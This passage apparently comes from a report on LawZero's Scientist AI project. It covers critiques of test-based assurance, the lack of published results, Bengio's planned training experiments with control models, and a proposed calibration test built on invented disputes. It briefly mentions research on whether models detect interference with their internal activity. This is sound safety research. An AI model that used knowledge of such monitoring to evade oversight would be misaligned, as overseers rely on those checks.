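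Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, doubts that tests could ever be enough. Worden argues that nobody can build a workable theory of how a large neural network behaves, so we can't infer anything about the next test case from those it has passed. Worden wants world models built with conventional software or symbolic AI instead. The argument seems too strong for calibration, which researchers can estimate from a random sample of questions without knowing how the network works. But the worry is fair for open disputes, because they aren't a random sample of the questions that researchers can check.

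### Experiments since June 2026

LawZero has not yet published results from a trained Predictor. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it gives requirements for the contextualization step but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper on July 2, calls the paper a formal case resting on assumptions and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

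Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, but it tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models could detect that someone had disturbed their internal activity, which has little to do with priors. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on November 10, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

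Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger pretrained model and measure whether honesty improves as training continues. Fine-tuning is cheaper and would produce a more capable model.

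Bengio said the team has already found that a little further training on any data lowers the benchmark scores of most open models, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the method makes models less capable. Testing for that requires a control model given the same amount of further training on the same text, without the new labels and objective.

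A small experiment of this kind could test the claim that matters most for priors. Researchers could write texts about invented disputes, decide in advance which side is right, and have many of the texts copy a single source of known reliability. They could then ask the original base model, the control and the Scientist AI version about each dispute. If the new training works, the Scientist AI version should give the source's claim a probability close to the source's reliability, around 0.70 in the bee example, however many texts copy it.
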